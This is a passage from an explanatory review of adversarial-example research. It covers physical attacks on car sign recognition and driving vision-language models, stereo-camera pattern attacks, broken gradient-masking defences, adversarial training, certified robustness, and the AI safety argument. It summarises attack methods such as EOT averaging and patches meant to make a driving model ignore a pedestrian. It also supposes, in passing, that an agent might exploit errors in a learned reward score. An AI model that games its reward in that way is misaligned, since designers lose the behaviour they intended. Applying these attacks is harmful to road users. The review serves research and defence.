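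*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker willing to make such visible changes could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. This is a strong objection to attacks that hide a sign, but it is weaker against stickers that make a car detect a sign that isn't there while looking harmless to people, because nobody would know to remove them.

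### Tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a maker of car electronics, tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car. They had no access to the car's model, so they made the signs with EOT on their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a separate classifier in more than 90% of the views. They then chose a final set by hand, printed the signs, and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

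About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had been selected from a larger set of candidates, so 40% isn't the success rate for all the candidates. The figure also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the team hadn't expected and chose to count as a success. Still, an attacker could select signs the same way and needs only one that works.

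Results from one car may not hold for others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test so far, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 with cameras that read road signs and show them to the driver. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, so there were five functions to attack.

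The team chose three published sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They made each attack using two detectors, so every function faced six altered signs, for 30 combinations in all. They ran each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

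Only two of the 30 combinations worked. That is a success rate of 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Both attacks succeeded against the stop-sign function of the same car, three times out of three. The other four altered signs had no effect on that function, so an attacker would have had to find the right sign by trial and error. Success on academic models was a poor guide to which attack would work on which car. One of the two successful attacks, for example, had a reported rate of only 18.9% in its original paper.

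The slow speed probably made the test easier for the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has more chances to read the sign correctly. The tests also used driver-assistance systems, and Wang and colleagues measured what the display showed, not whether a car drove through a junction.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

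Wang's team found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they have passed it.

To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To plant a fake sign, it has to work only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then:

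$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling the classifier at each of five independent moments. Hiding a real sign requires fooling it all five times, which happens 3.1% of the time. Planting a fake sign requires fooling it only once, which happens 96.9% of the time. Even with a 90% chance at each moment, hiding a sign works only 59% of the time.

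Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, in which x varies with distance, to printed signs and academic detectors whose workings the attacker fully knew. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For another attack, they estimated a 45.1% chance of hiding a sign and an 87.6% chance of faking one.

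These are calculations, since the team tried only hiding attacks on the real cars. Multiplying the probabilities also treats each moment as independent. A pattern that fools a detector at one moment probably has a better chance of fooling it at the next, which would make hiding easier than calculated. Memory also can't explain all of the road results, because the car without it resisted all six altered stop signs, while two of them fooled a car that remembered signs.

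The Illinois team had imagined a car that takes a majority vote across frames, which would reject a fake sign that appears in only a few of them. A car that acts on a single detection is less likely to miss a hidden sign but more likely to act on a fake one.

### Models that describe the road

Some newer experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and answers in words, such as "brake" or "maintain speed". In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three such open-source models: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They aimed to make the model drive on towards a pedestrian by putting adversarial patches on a bus shelter near a crossing, and to make it steer into a barrier by putting them on a motorway billboard.

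Patches made for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effect on another and produced the intended error there in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames, so a majority vote across frames would not correct it. But all the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, and none used a printed patch or a deployed system. Wang's results are a reason for caution, because those attacks had also transferred well between research models before most failed on cars.

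Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, digitally altered recorded driving videos. They reported success rates of up to 96.5% against Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, but only about 47% against Dolphins, which is built for driving. They judged success by how few words the model's descriptions of the original and altered videos shared. A changed description does not necessarily mean a dangerous driving decision, and an attacker on the street would have no way to edit the car's video.

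### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

An attacker may be able to fool a stereo camera with a repeating pattern, without a machine learning model. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in its left and right images and measuring how far it shifts between them. Many points on a repeating pattern look alike, so the software may match the wrong pair and miscalculate the distance.

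Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error. They tested two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, and on the ZED2 they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation, and they did not report an attack on a production car. The patterns worked on two conventional matching algorithms and on deep learning models that estimate depth, which suggests that replacing the algorithm with a neural network would not remove the problem.

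### The patterned Toyota

The most publicised physical attack of 2026 aimed instead to hide a car from a camera. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns to defeat surveillance software. In August, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a test in which a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of these patterns drove past a Flock licence-plate camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen also said the project's patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms they were tested against.

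The details that came out in September are less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it would not save a photo if its confidence was below 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the whole body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

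This test used a deployed commercial system, which most of the research since 2017 has not done. But it involved one car, and Carscoops gives no success rate over repeated runs and mentions no comparison with a plain wrap over the windows, so it's unclear how much the pattern contributed. Transfer between models remains an obstacle here too. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating any single model was a solved problem, and that the search was now for one pattern that works on many.

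## What did this work change in robustness research and AI safety?

The February post's warning about gradient masking proved right within a year. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for masked gradients in nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They attacked the defences that relied on randomness with EOT, the method used to make the cat image in the July post. They credited both ideas to the research papers behind the posts, though Athalye had also written the July post.

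The nine were the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model and offered no mathematical guarantee. The team attacked each under the conditions its designers had set, so nobody could object that the attack had broken the rules. Seven of the nine turned out to rely on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely and the seventh failed partly. Here are four of the complete failures:

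| Defence | What it does to the picture | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each brightness value with a row of on/off switches | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
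| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more typical | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding hides the gradient much as the model that answers only "airplane" does in the February post's thought experiment. It turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a tiny change in brightness usually leaves every digit the same. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoder to compute the model's answer, but replaced its sudden jumps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

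Goodfellow, the first author of the February post, was one of the four designers of thermometer encoding. The designers had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, worse than adversarial training alone. The designers' own tests had included a clue to this weakness. Examples made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, so this indirect attack worked better than the direct one.

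### Why averaging defeats a random defence

Random resizing and padding rescales a 299-pixel-wide picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible outcomes. The designers tested attacks tuned to a small fixed set of these outcomes and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible".

An EOT attacker can average gradients over a sample of the random outcomes instead of trying them all. Each gradient has a part common to most outcomes and a part peculiar to its own, and averaging over fresh random draws keeps the common part and shrinks the rest. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the target's score by 1 on average, but that the effect in a single draw is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the attacker the right direction only 58% of the time.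 Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 1 and gives the right direction 84% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it 98% of the time.

The finished picture fools the model under most of the possible random changes, so it hardly matters which one the defender draws. Making the changes more extreme doesn't solve the problem either, because the model still has to recognise ordinary pictures after the same changes. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero. They used the same approach on a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and ten draws per step gave useful gradients. The designers of that defence had tested it only with a one-step attack that used a single draw.

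EOT also weakens one reason to use random models. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) listed among the goals for security research a model that doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same input, because otherwise an attacker who finds one error can reuse it forever. An attacker can reuse an EOT picture even when the model is random.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also listed five signs of masking. For example, one-step attacks beat many-step ones, or a larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attacker. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might miss some cases, but other researchers began using it as a pass-or-fail test for defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that passes the test but doesn't protect the network. It adds random noise inside the network, at levels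 learned during training. On 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise was 50.9% accurate under a ten-step PGD attack. One version of the noise seemed to raise that to 60.6%, but when the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws, accuracy was 44.5%, slightly worse than without the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the test, but said that even this might not catch every case.

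### What adversarial training achieved

The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, trains on examples made with PGD. In the notation used so far, it looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and training is meant to reduce its average. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever attack is practical to run. A model can learn to mask its gradients against a one-step attack, but this is much harder against an attack with many steps.

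On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the PGD-trained model misclassified more than half of the attacked images (47% accuracy at ε = 0.031), but Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. The February post's conclusion that adversarial training mostly flattens the model was therefore too broad. It fits one-step training better than the PGD version that followed later in 2017.

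The best accuracy under attack on almost exactly the same test is now about 75%. RobustBench, a public ranking, measures each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 model is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean pictures, and that none of the 98 models listed for this test is newer than 2024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 74% as the state of the art.

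The difference comes from one step that *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added to the leading adversarially trained models. The step replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. It is flat near the average, so its gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues added it after training partly because training through it would not work. A flat step also made thermometer encoding look robust. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, whereas the standard set by Athalye and colleagues is an attack designed for the particular defence, so 73.71% is the safer figure to rely on.

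Reaching that 74% took a great deal of computing. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on 300 million artificial images and beat the previous best by three points. They fitted curves to many smaller training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

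They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on the test would also be about 90%. Some of these pictures no longer looked like their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score would be the wrong goal, because a model could reach it only by agreeing with labels that people would reject.

Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy. The top model's 93.6% on clean pictures is 5.9 points below the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5%. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share p of the inputs are adversarial, a model's overall accuracy is

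$$(1-p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust one scores higher overall once p exceeds about 7.3%. In 2018, Goodfellow gave almost the same threshold, 7.1%, for a defence on ImageNet, and noted that such thresholds are uncertain because a better attack may lower the robust model's score.

### Defences with a guarantee

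Goodfellow and Papernot kept looking for a way to end the cycle of defence and attack. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) suggested building tools that verify a model's behaviour instead of testing it against known attacks. The February post had expressed pessimism about proofs, and in general that pessimism was justified. For common neural networks, deciding whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of a picture is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

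Designers can avoid that problem by building networks whose outputs cannot change quickly. Brau and colleagues review ten years of work on these *Lipschitz-bounded* networks. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, then changing the input by a distance d changes its list of scores by a distance of at most Ld. The gap between the top score and the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2·Ld. So the label can't change within a radius of

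$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

The network computes both scores anyway, so the guarantee takes almost no extra computation. For L = 1 and a gap of 0.34, the radius is 0.24. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one on a CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a much larger gap, 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 eliminated it.

Randomness can also give a guarantee if the defender uses it differently. In *randomized smoothing*, the model labels many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The defended model is now the average over the noise, so an attacker gains nothing by discovering that average. The proof covers every attack within the radius, with a chosen level of confidence, but each prediction requires running the network many times.

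These guarantees are the closest image classification has come to those of differential privacy, which Goodfellow and Papernot used as a comparison in 2017, but they are much narrower. Each one covers only changes up to a certain size, measured in a certain way. Within that range, it ensures only that the model's label stays the same, even if that label is wrong.

### The argument about AI safety

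In the February post, OpenAI gave a reason besides security for studying adversarial examples, calling them "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". OpenAI wrote that people who think about AI safety usually consider the hardest case, which is how to make agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that simple classifiers and game-playing programs already behave in ways that nobody intended. Researchers can produce and count these failures whenever they like, which they could not do with agents that did not exist yet.

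There is a modest and an ambitious way to read this. On the modest reading, adversarial examples are evidence that a system can do well on every ordinary test without having learned what its designers wanted. The evidence for that is strong. Goodfellow compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. (The cleverhans library takes its name from the horse.)

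The ambitious reading is that learning to fix these failures would also help researchers fix the failures of more powerful systems. There is little evidence for this so far, because the fixes have hardly carried over even to other attacks on the same pictures. Goodfellow said in 2018 that the hope had been that something simple would solve the small-change problem and then also work on inputs that are harder to test. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the measure being tested, and they did not extend beyond it. For example, the PGD-trained model for handwritten digits withstood months of public attacks that limited the change to each pixel, but attackers broke it by limiting the total change across all pixels instead.

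Another gap in the analogy is that an adversarial example needs an attacker, while the worry about very intelligent agents is that they may go wrong without one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* contains a partial answer, though it was not offered as a defence of the post. The paper describes adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. An attacker optimises a picture until the classifier's score for "cat" no longer has anything to do with cats. An agent rewarded by a learned score is also optimising against that score, and could find its errors without any ill intent. This version of the safety argument is more plausible than the post's own. It gives a reason to expect similar failures, but no evidence that the same repairs would work.

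"Short term" was too optimistic. After nine years, the best models still get about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. The accompanying claim, that the problem was hard enough to need a serious research effort, has held up better. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers trying to protect language models from attack have taken the resources needed for even moderate robustness on small pictures as a sign of how difficult, or even futile, their own task may be.

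### A toy game and unrealistic attackers

Most of the research that followed used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change each pixel by at most ε. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow, who had helped establish these rules, called them a toy game and "not a current, applied security problem".

The rules exist because scoring a model on an arbitrary input requires the correct label, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If a picture differs only slightly from a labelled one, the researcher can reuse the old label. Goodfellow therefore thought ε should ideally be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, so that the test covers more inputs. He considered it a misconception that the changes should be too small to see. He saw the game as simple enough to study but still hard to win, and compared it to the fruit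 fly in biology.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues asked whether any real attacker is limited to small changes to an input. They looked for a product or service where an attack would fail if a person could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers create their image advertisements from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. Yet well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed the small-change limit, and many presented the work as security.

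To show how little the rules cover, the team attacked the same PGD-trained digit model with changes that were easy to see. Changing only the background pixels, which left the digit readable, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without access to its internals.

Their simplest attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on such pictures make this easier. By Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, the best undefended model misclassifies about one picture in 200, while the most robust one misclassifies about one in 16.

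Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that security depends on more than the number of errors, because some are much easier to exploit than others. A one-step attack produces an error almost every time on an undefended model, and the same picture may fool other models too. A random test set is a poor measure of errors like these. How to weigh them against ordinary mistakes depends on how often attackers will be present, which is the calculation above. Goodfellow also defended research on small changes to inputs as basic science that might help security later.

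This criticism weakens the post's security argument more than its safety argument. A company protecting a product should start with what its attackers can do, and they rarely need invisible changes. The modest version of the safety argument depends only on a failure that reveals a gap between what the designers wanted and what the model learned, even if no realistic attacker would cause it. Gilmer's team came close to this position when they suggested that researchers could present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning instead of security.

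### Who uses the post's definition

The February post's clearest influence on later research is its definition of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* adopts the definition word for word and cites the post as its first reference. The definition suited the paper's argument because it emphasizes the attacker rather than the size of the change to the input.

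Goodfellow also preferred this definition because it measures mistakes against correct behaviour instead of human perception, so people can be wrong too, and a model could in principle be harder to fool than a person. The definition also includes inputs that fail to fool the model. If it excluded them, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. It also covers unusual natural inputs that someone chooses on purpose, such as Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which an image-tagging model labelled only "material".

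But Goodfellow was an author of both the post and *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, so this is weak evidence of wider influence. Athalye and colleagues used the narrower sense in the same year, in which the altered input must be close to the original and the model must get it wrong. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described an adversarial example as an input that people can't distinguish from a legitimate one. They kept the word "attack" because it is short, and noted that their mathematics doesn't require intent.
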